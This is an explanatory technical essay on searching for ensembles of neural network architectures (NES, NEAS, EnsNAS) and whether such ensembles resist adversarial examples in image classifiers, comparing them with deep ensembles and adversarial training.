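# Ensembles of Searched Architectures and Adversarial Robustness

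## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network that classifies images turns an image's pixel values into a score for each possible label. Its architecture and weights determine what it does. The architecture is the set of operations the network applies and how they connect, and the weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For years, engineers designed architectures by hand. Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to search a defined set of candidate architectures for one that performs well.

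Neural architecture search (NAS) usually produces one architecture. Ensemble search, a smaller line of research, produces several and combines the predictions of the resulting networks. Researchers have asked whether such an ensemble also resists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network mislabel them. They hope that a change tailored to one architecture will fail on the others, so that the ensemble still gives the right answer. Most of the direct evidence comes from small image classifiers, and the results depend heavily on how many of the networks the attacker can see.

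### What a search space contains

The survey *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) classifies NAS methods by their search space (the set of candidates), search strategy (how the algorithm moves through that set) and performance estimation (how it judges a candidate without training it in full). To keep the problem manageable, many methods search only for a cell, which is a small block of operations. A fixed skeleton then stacks copies of the cell into a complete network.

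The best-known space of this kind comes from *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), short for Differentiable Architecture Search. The name refers to both the search method and the space it searches. A DARTS cell is a directed graph with seven nodes. Each node holds an intermediate version of the image, and each edge applies one operation to it. Two nodes hold the outputs of the two previous cells, four sum the results they receive from earlier nodes, and the last joins those four. An edge can apply any of eight operations: four kinds of convolution (small filters that slide across the image), two kinds of pooling (which replace each neighbourhood of values with its maximum or average), an identity operation that copies the input, and a "zero" operation that means no connection. The search designs two cells. The "normal" cell fills most of the network, and the "reduction" cell, which lowers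 the image's resolution, appears one third and two thirds of the way through.

This space is usually said to contain about $10^{25}$ architectures. The four middle nodes of a cell have two, three, four and five possible inputs, which makes 14 edges. Eight choices on each edge give $8^{14} \approx 4 \times 10^{12}$ cells, and pairing a normal cell with a reduction cell squares that number. That is the size of the space during the search, but a finished DARTS cell keeps only the two strongest inputs to each node, and Liu and colleagues put the number of finished architectures at about $10^{18}$.

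Dong and Yang (2020) built a far smaller space, *NAS-Bench-201*, so that they could train every candidate in it. Its cell has four nodes joined by six edges, and each edge takes one of five operations: zero, a skip connection (the identity), a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution or 3×3 average pooling. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ candidates. They trained all of them on three image collections and published the results. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet-16-120 is a 120-class portion of the larger ImageNet collection shrunk to 16×16 pixels. Researchers can therefore look up any candidate's results and find the best one, whereas nobody can know which candidate is best in DARTS. Both spaces are still standard for testing search methods, and the evaluation of *SEKI* (2025), a search method driven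 by large language models, covers both.

When a search space is too large to try every candidate, most of the computation goes into evaluating candidates. Early searches trained candidates one at a time, and Liu and colleagues cite two that took 2,000 and 3,150 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The usual remedy is a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate and lets them share weights. After training the supernet once, an algorithm can estimate how good a candidate is by running only the part of the supernet that corresponds to it. In DARTS, each edge of the supernet computes a weighted mixture of all eight operations, and gradient descent adjusts the mixing weights together with the network's ordinary weights until some operations outweigh the others. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling*, instead update one randomly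 drawn candidate at each training step, so that all candidates receive about the same amount of training. The shared weights are used only to compare candidates. After choosing a cell, Liu and colleagues discarded those weights and trained the final network from scratch.

The cell that DARTS found had a 2.76% error rate on CIFAR-10, and the best of 24 architectures drawn at random from the same space reached 3.29%. Good designs are evidently not rare in this space, so someone searching for a varied set of architectures does not have to accept bad ones.

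### Two kinds of ensemble

An ensemble of $M$ networks, or members, averages their outputs. If $f_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that member $i$ assigns to input $x$, the ensemble's prediction is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x).$$

*Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of ensemble. A deep ensemble trains one fixed architecture several times from different random starting weights. An architecture ensemble also varies the starting weights, but its members have different architectures. The deep ensemble is the right control because it also benefits from averaging several networks, so only the architecture ensemble's additional benefit can be credited to the differences in architecture.

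Zaidi and colleagues prove that when an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its loss on any input is no larger than the average of its members' losses. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. How far the ensemble's loss falls below the average depends on how much the members differ, so ensemble search looks for networks that are accurate on their own and also make different predictions. A common measure of that difference is predictive disagreement, which is how often two members give different labels to the same ordinary input.

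Choosing the members of an ensemble is harder than choosing one network, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with their size. Even a small search space like NAS-Bench-201 allows $15{,}625^3$ ordered choices of three members, close to four trillion. Existing algorithms either train a limited pool of networks and select from it, or learn a probability distribution over architectures and sample sets from it. *SQUAD* (2026) uses the second approach to pick the members of an ensemble whose networks can stop computing early.

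### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a definition that fits nearly all the work on image classifiers. Let $g$ be a classifier that assigns a score $g_k$ to each class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly labels $c$. An adversarial example for $g$ at $x$ is an image $z$ such that

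$$\arg\max_k \, g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x, z) \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}.$$

In words, the top-scoring label is now wrong, the distance $d$ from the original is at most $\epsilon$, and $z$ is still a valid image (a member of the set $\mathcal{D}$). The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ only has meaning together with a distance measure. The most common measure, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to about eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which a person will barely notice.

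Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear classifier to explain why such small changes matter. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with the number of values even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed, and even a tiny CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem.

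The same reasoning led them to a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $z = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that makes some wrong label outscore the right one. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning by the user: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), another gradient attack, FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

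The choice of attack matters because robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, is only an upper limit that a stronger attack can lower. Claims of robustness that rest on FGSM alone therefore deserve little weight. PGD can also fail, because if a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

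Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture and trained weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has neither, but can send the classifier many slightly different images and watch how its answers change, or train a substitute network, make adversarial examples against it, and try them on the classifier. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one it was made against.

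Attacks on an ensemble can also be single-member or whole-ensemble, and papers do not always make clear which kind was used. In a single-member attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on one member and then shows it to the whole ensemble. In a whole-ensemble attack, the attacker computes it on the combined output of all members. Both can be called "white-box". Shu and colleagues use the term for tests in which the attacker knows everything about one randomly drawn member and does not use the others.

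The main defence that involves no ensemble is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated afresh as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

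The inner part finds the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that damage. Running PGD inside the training loop multiplies the computation that training requires. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, and later variants have improved on that figure. In 2020 Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated.

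### How little ordinary training protects a network

Without adversarial training, robust accuracy against a competent white-box attack is essentially zero. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked eight CIFAR-10 classifiers at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Three of them represent the three families they compared: ResNet-56, a conventional convolutional network; BiT-M-R101x3, a large convolutional network first trained on a much bigger image collection; and ViT-L-16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

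| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 92.8% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 98.7% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.1% | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attack columns use 1,000 images that each network had labelled correctly before the attack, so 0.0% means that the attack made the network mislabel all of them. The FGSM column shows how a weak test can mislead. BiT-M-R101x3 appears robust to FGSM, which takes one step, but has no accuracy left after only 20 steps of PGD. All eight networks, despite their different designs, fell to 0.0% under APGD.

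These numbers also limit what averaging can guarantee. The guarantee that Zaidi and colleagues proved holds for altered images as well as ordinary ones, so the worst loss an attacker can cause in an ensemble is at most the average of the worst losses the attacker can cause in its members separately. When an attacker can drive every member to near-total failure, that bound is too high to be useful. Any real protection has to come from the difficulty of fooling several members with the same change.

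### The argument, premise by premise

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early version of the idea, that each network might have its own quirks and averaging over many networks might cancel the effect of adversarial examples. They trained twelve networks of one design on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from different random seeds. Using FGSM with a budget of 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples aimed at a single member. Combining copies of one architecture hardly helped, at least at that large budget and without special training. The case for architecture ensembles therefore has to rest on the architectures being different, and it needs four premises.

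1. Different architectures make different mistakes. Zaidi and colleagues offer some support: they trained five random DARTS architectures from 20 starting points each, and when they mapped the networks' predictions on test images, the predictions clustered by architecture. But those were ordinary images. Two networks can disagree about a blurry photograph of a cat and still share a weakness to the same perturbation.

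2. A perturbation that fools one architecture tends not to fool the others. Shu and colleagues rely on this when they write that examples made with one model are "unlikely to fool all models in an ensemble". Goodfellow and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. In their account, networks that learn the same task end up computing similar functions whatever their design, so the same directions of change should hurt all of them.

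3. The attacker cannot simply aim at all of the members. This is a claim about access more than about networks. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so an attacker who holds every member's weights can run PGD on $F$ itself, at roughly $M$ times the cost of attacking one network. Something has to stand in the way, such as secrecy about the members or a random choice among them for each query.

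4. The gain exceeds what the same computing cost would buy in another form. An ensemble of three takes about three times as much computation per image as one member. The same money could pay for three copies of the best single design, or for one larger network with adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. An architecture ensemble that beats only a single, ordinarily trained network has beaten an opponent that scores zero.

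## Searching for a set of architectures by building a pool and selecting from it

Zaidi and colleagues were the first to automate the choice of an ensemble's architectures in search spaces as rich as the DARTS space, a task they call neural ensemble search (NES). Their method trains a few hundred networks and then picks a handful that predict well together.

### The search problem

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the search space, and let $f_{\theta,\alpha}$ be a network with architecture $\alpha$ and weights $\theta$. The aim is to find $M$ architectures whose averaged predictions have the lowest loss on validation data, meaning labelled images held back from training:

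$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_{\theta_i,\alpha_i}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_i \in \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta,\alpha_i}) \;\text{ for each } i.$$

This is a two-level optimisation. The lower level trains each network independently. The upper level compares whole sets of trained networks, so the value of an architecture depends on the other networks in its set.

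The search therefore runs over $\mathcal{A}^M$ instead of $\mathcal{A}$, as the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) also notes. For ten members from DARTS, there are about $10^{180}$ ordered choices. Among so many sets, some will do well on the validation images by luck, so the risk of overfitting grows too. Zaidi and colleagues rejected the option of treating the ensemble as a single large network and running ordinary NAS on it, because earlier experiments had found that training members jointly, through one loss, works worse than training them separately, especially when the networks are large.

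### How much averaging can gain

Zaidi and colleagues' guarantee, that an ensemble's loss is at most the average of its members' losses, is the upper half of a two-sided bound. For the lower half they imagine an "oracle" ensemble, which looks up the true label of each image and uses only the member that gives that label the highest probability. Nobody could deploy such a thing, since it needs the answer in advance, but it marks the best that any choice among the members could achieve. If member $i$ gives the correct label probability $p_i$, then

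$$\underbrace{-\log \max_i p_i}_{\text{oracle loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big)}_{\text{ensemble loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \big(-\log p_i\big)}_{\text{average member loss}}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an average never exceeds the largest number in it and $-\log$ is decreasing. The right-hand one is Jensen's inequality. Since $-\log$ is convex, its value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points.

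Suppose three members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their losses, in natural logarithms, are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, which average 0.607. The ensemble gives the correct label a probability of $(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6$, for a loss of 0.511. The oracle uses the first member, so its loss is 0.105. The ensemble's loss is therefore 0.096 lower than the members' average loss. If all three members had given the correct label 0.6, each loss would be 0.511 and averaging would not have reduced it.

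Zaidi and colleagues use the oracle loss to measure diversity. A lower value means more variety if other things are equal, but often they aren't. If the three probabilities are changed to 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3, the oracle loss drops to 0.010 while the ensemble's loss rises slightly, to 0.516. A low oracle loss shows that some member gave the correct answer a high probability, which helps the ensemble only if the average reflects it.

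### Forward selection

Since nobody can search $\mathcal{A}^M$ directly, Zaidi and colleagues split the work in two. They train a pool of $K$ networks, each independently, and then choose $M$ of them by a greedy procedure called forward selection:

1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. Try adding each network left in the pool, and compute the validation loss of the resulting average.
3. Keep the network that gives the lowest loss and take it out of the pool.
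4. Repeat until the ensemble has $M$ members.

The example below shows why this differs from taking the $M$ best networks. Its entries are the probabilities that three networks assign to the correct labels of two validation images.

| Network | Image 1 | Image 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Forward selection picks A first. Adding B would give a total loss of 0.83, while adding C gives 0.75, so it picks C next, even though C is the worst of the three when used alone. C is chosen because it is correct where A's predictions are uncertain, not because the procedure rewards disagreement itself.

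The selection step takes little compute because it needs only each network's stored predictions. Greedily choosing ten members from a pool of 400 means computing 3,955 averages, whereas checking every possible set of ten would mean computing about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$. A greedy search can miss the best set because it never removes a member once chosen, but it matched or beat the seven alternatives that Zaidi and colleagues tried, which included taking the top $M$ networks and learning a weight for each. Selection also did not overfit the validation images, since using only a tenth of them gave almost the same test loss. Zaidi and colleagues attribute this to selection having little to fit, as it determines only which networks are included.

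### Two ways to fill the pool

NES-RS (for random search), the simpler of the two algorithms, draws $K$ architectures uniformly at random from the search space, trains each one and runs forward selection on the trained networks. This is a reasonable approach because random DARTS architectures are seldom bad and all the training runs can go on in parallel.

NES-RE builds the pool by regularized evolution, an existing NAS method that keeps a population of networks, repeatedly adds a mutated copy of a good one and discards the oldest. In the ordinary version, the parent is the network with the best validation loss in a random subset of the population. Zaidi and colleagues changed how the algorithm picks the parent. On DARTS, their version runs as follows:

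1. Train 50 random architectures as the starting population.
2. Use forward selection to find the ten networks in the population that make the best ensemble, and draw one of the ten at random as the parent.
3. Mutate the parent, for instance by replacing a 5×5 convolution on one edge with max pooling, or by making an edge start from a different node.
4. Train the mutated network, add it to the population and remove the oldest network.
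5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ networks have been trained, then run forward selection on every network trained along the way, including those that have left the population.

A network can therefore become a parent because it complements others, even if it is mediocre alone. Each mutation is a small change. When Zaidi and colleagues made twenty variants of each of five architectures, each with a single mutation, the variants' predictions clustered around those of their parents.

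Training the pool takes almost all of the computation. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the pool had 400 networks that took about 40 minutes each to train, or 267 hours on one graphics processor. For Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64×64 images in 200 classes, it had 200 networks that took about three hours each, or 600 hours. Shu and colleagues, who instead sample architectures from a learned distribution, call this much computation excessive. Much of it goes into finding good architectures, though, and a deep ensemble often requires that work too, since one must train all 400 random architectures to find the best one to copy.

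### Results on ordinary images

Zaidi and colleagues compared ten-member ensembles from NES with ten-member deep ensembles, each of which used one of three architectures: the best one from a random search, the published DARTS cell, or AmoebaNet, which regularized evolution had found in earlier work. The table gives the percentage of test images that each ensemble misclassified.

| Images | Deep ensemble, random search | Deep ensemble, AmoebaNet | Deep ensemble, DARTS | NES-RS | NES-RE |
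|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.5 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 37.4 | 37.0 |

NES has the lowest error in every row, but it beats the best deep ensemble by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. All the CIFAR errors are far above the 2.76% that Liu and colleagues reported for the DARTS cell, because Zaidi and colleagues trained smaller networks and did not add cropped or flipped copies of images to the CIFAR training set.

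NAS-Bench-201 allows a harder test because researchers can look up the best architecture in the whole search space and build a deep ensemble from it. With three members in each ensemble, NES-RS had a lower error than that deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 (23.3% against 26.4%) and ImageNet-16-120 (48.1% against 49.9%), but a higher error on CIFAR-10 (7.7% against 7.2%).

NES has an advantage in these comparisons that is unrelated to architecture. It picks its members from hundreds of trained networks, so it can keep the ones that happened to start from good random weights, while a standard deep ensemble uses its copies without selecting among them. The effect was visible on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where Zaidi and colleagues retrained the best architecture and the new copies were worse than the original.

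They therefore ran a control on Tiny ImageNet. They fixed one architecture, trained a large pool of copies from different starting weights, and used forward selection to choose ten. This improved the deep ensembles, but when each method trained 400 networks, both NES algorithms still had a lower loss than the best of these controls. NES-RE had a lower loss even when it trained only 200. Selection explains part of the gain, and varying the architecture adds a further improvement.

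Varying the training settings can also be worthwhile. In another experiment, every network in the ensemble used the DARTS cell, but the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, varied. On CIFAR-100, that ensemble's error was 28.1%, slightly better than the 28.4% of both NES algorithms. On CIFAR-10, it was 8.1%, compared with 8.0% for NES-RS and 7.7% for NES-RE.

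### Do different architectures make different mistakes?

The first premise is that they do, and the usual evidence is predictive disagreement. Zaidi and colleagues measure how often two members give different labels, average this over all pairs, and divide by the members' average error rate. Without this normalisation, accurate networks would look alike merely because they are usually right. A value of 0.948 therefore means that if members err on 12% of images, two of them disagree on about 11% of images, not 95%.

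| CIFAR-10 ensemble | Normalised disagreement | Oracle loss | Average member loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, random search | 0.823 | 0.125 | 0.438 |
| Deep ensemble, DARTS | 0.932 | 0.093 | 0.513 |
| Deep ensemble, AmoebaNet | 0.947 | 0.103 | 0.552 |
| NES-RS | 0.948 | 0.086 | 0.485 |
| NES-RE | 0.943 | 0.088 | 0.493 |

The ensemble of different architectures is clearly more varied than copies of the random-search architecture, but on CIFAR-10 ten copies of AmoebaNet disagree as often as ten different architectures. On CIFAR-100 the AmoebaNet copies disagree slightly more than the NES-RS members, at 0.946 compared with 0.934. NES has higher disagreement than all three deep ensembles only on Tiny ImageNet, where NES-RS reaches 0.772 and the DARTS copies reach 0.749. When NES beats AmoebaNet on CIFAR-10, then, it does so because its individual members are better, with an average loss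 of 0.485 compared with 0.552.

The ratio also reveals how many mistakes the members share. Suppose two members each err on a fraction $e$ of images, both err on a fraction $b$, and on a fraction $c$ both err but give different wrong labels. They disagree whenever exactly one is right, which happens on $2(e-b)$ of the images, and also on those $c$. Setting the total equal to $0.948e$ gives

$$2(e - b) + c = 0.948\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{1.052\,e + c}{2} \;\ge\; 0.526\,e.$$

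More than half of the images that fool one member of the NES-RS ensemble therefore also fool a second member, even though nobody was attacking it. If the members' errors never coincided, the ratio would be at least 2. Different architectures differ somewhat in their mistakes but share most of them.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared architecture with other sources of variety among 82 ImageNet models. It paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with other models and measured how often exactly one model of a pair was right. Most of the analysis used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, to limit the effect of accuracy differences on the results. Errors overlapped most when only the starting weights differed, and progressively less when the training settings, architecture, training objective or training data differed, in that order. The best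 pair combined ResNet-50 (76.5%) with ALIGN (75.5%), a model trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, and reached 83.4%.

This supports the premise for ordinary images, since changing the architecture had more effect than changing the random start or the settings, though its effect was in the middle of the range. The architectures that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared included vision transformers and several families of convolutional network. DARTS candidates should differ less, because they all fill the same skeleton with the same small set of operations.

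### When more disagreement hurts

Training an ensemble's members to disagree more can improve ensembles of small networks but often harms ensembles of large ones. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 574 ensembles, training the members of each together with a loss term that rewarded or penalised differences between their predictions. With small networks, rewarding diversity improved the ensemble in 73% of 86 trials. With large networks, it made the ensemble worse in 61% of 134 trials and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks fell from 71.5% to 70.2% under the strongest reward tested.

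They attribute this to the high confidence of large networks. If four members each give the correct label a probability of 0.99, they can differ more only if at least one gives it a lower probability, which lowers the average. Diversity is useful on images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but a training loss cannot single out those images in advance. Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which the reward had increased diversity most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified the majority correctly.

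Their second experiment is more relevant to searched architectures because it did not force ensemble members to differ. They formed over a thousand four-member ensembles from 31 CIFAR-10 and 92 ImageNet architectures, grouping networks of similar quality. At equal member quality, ensembles of mixed architectures did slightly better than ensembles of a single architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions, so choosing members for variety meant passing over better ones.

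These results do not make architecture ensembles harmful. Forward selection minimises the ensemble's loss and does not reward disagreement, so it avoids the problem described in the first experiment. When Zaidi and colleagues added a diversity bonus to the selection step, it helped NES-RS a little if carefully tuned and hurt NES-RE. The second experiment is a more serious challenge, because the gains in Zaidi and colleagues' main tests come from modest-sized networks, where variety is easiest to find. They also tested larger networks, with about three million weights each and a pool of 90. NES matched or beat the deep ensembles there, but they say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

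All of these experiments measure disagreement by its effect on accuracy. Predictive disagreement on ordinary images cannot establish whether members respond differently to an attack, because members could be too alike to improve accuracy and still differ in their response to an attack, or the reverse.

### Corrupted images are not attacks

Zaidi and colleagues describe their ensembles as robust, but they tested specifically for robustness to dataset shift, where the images a network is used on differ from those it was trained on. They used a standard set of 19 image corruptions, each with five levels of severity. They applied fifteen, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, to the test images. They used the other four (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered saturation) to create a second set of validation images. No network was trained on corrupted images, but forward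 selection used the corrupted validation images to choose the ensemble's members.

At the highest corruption severity on CIFAR-10, with ten members from the DARTS search space, NES-RE misclassified 37.4% of images, while the deep ensembles misclassified between 41.1% and 42.9%. This margin of 3.7 to 5.5 points is much wider than the one on clean images. However, the comparison somewhat favors NES-RE, because its members were selected using corrupted images, while the published DARTS and AmoebaNet architectures came from searches on clean images. Among the deep ensembles, only the random-search one also used corrupted images for selection. Zaidi and colleagues picked its architecture by its loss on the corrupted validation set.

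Results on NAS-Bench-201 show how much that helps. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble of the architecture that is best on clean images had an error of 46.3%. Choosing a single architecture by its loss on corrupted images instead lowered the error to 37.1%, and NES-RS lowered it to 32.5%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from choosing with relevant validation data, while all members still shared one architecture. The remaining third is still substantial. On Tiny ImageNet, the deep ensembles that also used forward selection did worse than NES at the highest severity. On CIFAR-10, also at the highest severity, the ensemble with varied training settings had an error of 40.8%, against 38.1% for NES-RS and 34.9% for NES-RE.

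Other researchers disagree about whether diversity is what protects an ensemble under shift. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that accuracy on clean images predicts accuracy on shifted images by the same rule for ensembles as for single networks. One larger network could match the ensemble on both, and they report the same for ensembles of mixed architectures. In contrast, *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) reports that a training term rewarding diversity raised the accuracy of five-member deep ensembles on corrupted images by 3.6%. The NAS-Bench-201 results don't follow Abe and colleagues' rule, since NES-RS was slightly worse than the best deep ensemble on clean images and far better on corrupted ones. The most likely reason is again the corrupted validation data, which Abe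 and colleagues' ensembles did not use.

Whatever the cause, robustness to corruptions such as fog does not carry over to adversarial attacks. Corruptions do not depend on the network, so the relevant quantity is the average loss over them. An attacker, however, looks for the change within the perturbation budget that increases the loss most.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, an attack moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, because all $n$ shifts push the same way. Random noise of the same size pushes in both directions, so most of its effect cancels. If the weights are of similar size, the noise typically moves the output by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attack therefore moves the output about 55 times as far as the noise does. This is why a network can classify images correctly despite visible noise and still misclassify them under an attack too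 small to see.

Zaidi and colleagues ran no adversarial attack on any ensemble. The attacks on NES-RS came later, from Shu and colleagues.

### One-shot search with shared layers

One way to avoid training hundreds of networks is to use a supernet. Zaidi and colleagues trained one, drew random architectures from it, ran forward selection on predictions made with the shared weights, and retrained the selected architectures from scratch. This took far less compute, but the ensembles were worse than those of NES-RS and NES-RE. The researchers attribute this to weight sharing, because architectures often rank differently with shared weights than after separate training. Narayanan, Zela and Saikia (2021), in *Multi-headed Neural Ensemble Search*, reduced compute in another way, by making the members separate heads on one network.

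*One-Shot Neural Ensemble Architecture Search by Diversity-Guided Search Space Shrinking* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) addresses the ranking problem directly. Its method, NEAS, looks for small ensembles that could run on a phone. The members share their early layers and then branch into separate paths, and NEAS also searches over where they split. Each layer can use one of seven operations, and even two members allow more than $10^{33}$ combinations.

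NEAS makes this space smaller while the supernet trains. Every 20 passes through the training data, it scores the combinations of operations that the members could use at a given layer, and it discards the 20 with the lowest scores. The score is a determinant that rises with the accuracy of the paths containing those operations and falls with the similarity of their outputs. For two members whose operations $i$ and $j$ have quality $r_i$ and $r_j$ and similarity $s$, where 1 means identical, it comes to

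$$\text{score} = r_i^2\, r_j^2\, (1 - s^2).$$

Two operations of quality 1 and similarity 0.9 score 0.19. Two weaker operations, of quality 0.8 but similarity 0.5, score 0.31 and so remain longer than the stronger pair. After the supernet is trained, an evolutionary search uses it to find the best ensemble within a limit on computation, and that ensemble is then retrained from scratch.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this made the supernet's ranking of candidates more accurate. They trained 30 sampled candidates separately and measured the rank correlation between their true ranking and the supernet's, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.45 without shrinking, 0.42 when they discarded combinations on accuracy alone, and 0.65 with the diversity score. The final ensemble's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.3% to 77.9%.

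They also compared a pair of different members with two copies of either one, using nearly the same amount of computation. The different members scored 78.9% and 79.0% alone and 80.0% together. Two copies of one reached 79.4% together and two copies of the other 79.6%, although each copy was at least as good alone. This suggests that the two designs complement each other, but the gain over the better pair of copies is 0.4 points, and they don't report how much it would vary from run to run.

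In two other comparisons, their ensembles were more accurate with fewer members and with shared layers. The members of the 80.0% ensemble share their first 16 layers. An ensemble with no shared layers reached only 78.5%, while using slightly more computation. With total computation held roughly constant, accuracy fell from 80.0% with two members to 79.5% with three and 78.5% with five, because each member had to be smaller. This result matters for the fourth premise, which compares ensembles with other uses of the same computing budget.

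Chen and colleagues also describe the ensemble as robust in another sense. They used it as the front end of an object detector on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, where it scored 33.0 on the standard accuracy measure, against 29.9 for MobileNetV3, a well-known network designed for phones. This tests whether the learned features are useful for another task, not whether the ensemble withstands corrupted images or attacks. The shared layers are a reason for caution about attacks, because any change that distorts their output affects both members at once.

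### Choosing one design for every member

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work at the Chinese internet company Alibaba on systems that predict whether a user will click on something. In *AgenticRS-EnsNAS*, they say that such systems commonly average the predictions of 50 to 200 copies of one model, so testing a new architecture properly means training all the copies. Their method, EnsNAS, trains two copies and predicts how the full ensemble would perform.

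The prediction depends on every member having the same design. For an architecture $\pi$, let $E$ be one copy's expected squared error, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its predictions and $\rho$ the correlation between two copies. The error of $M$ copies is then

$$E_{\text{ens}}(\pi) = E(\pi) - \sigma^2(\pi)\,\frac{M-1}{M}\,\big(1 - \rho(\pi)\big).$$

The less correlated the copies, the more averaging removes. From this they derive a rule for replacing the current design $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Let $\Delta E$ be the new design's single-copy error minus the old one's. The rule, rearranged, accepts the new design if the fall in correlation, scaled by the variance, outweighs that change:

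$$\sigma^2(\pi)\,\Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\big[\rho(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \rho(\pi)\big] > \Delta E.$$

With 100 copies and a variance of 0.02, a design whose individual copies are 0.001 worse is still worth adopting if it lowers the correlation by just over 0.05.

The paper presents the rule as a guarantee, but the proof assumes that the old and new designs have the same variance. Suppose the old design has variance 0.02 and correlation 0.8, and the new one has the same error, variance 0.01 and correlation 0.7. The rule accepts the new design because its correlation is lower, but the benefit of averaging shrinks from about 0.004 to about 0.003, so the new ensemble is worse. The published pseudocode also reverses the sign of $\Delta E$, so following it literally would make it easier for a less accurate candidate to pass.

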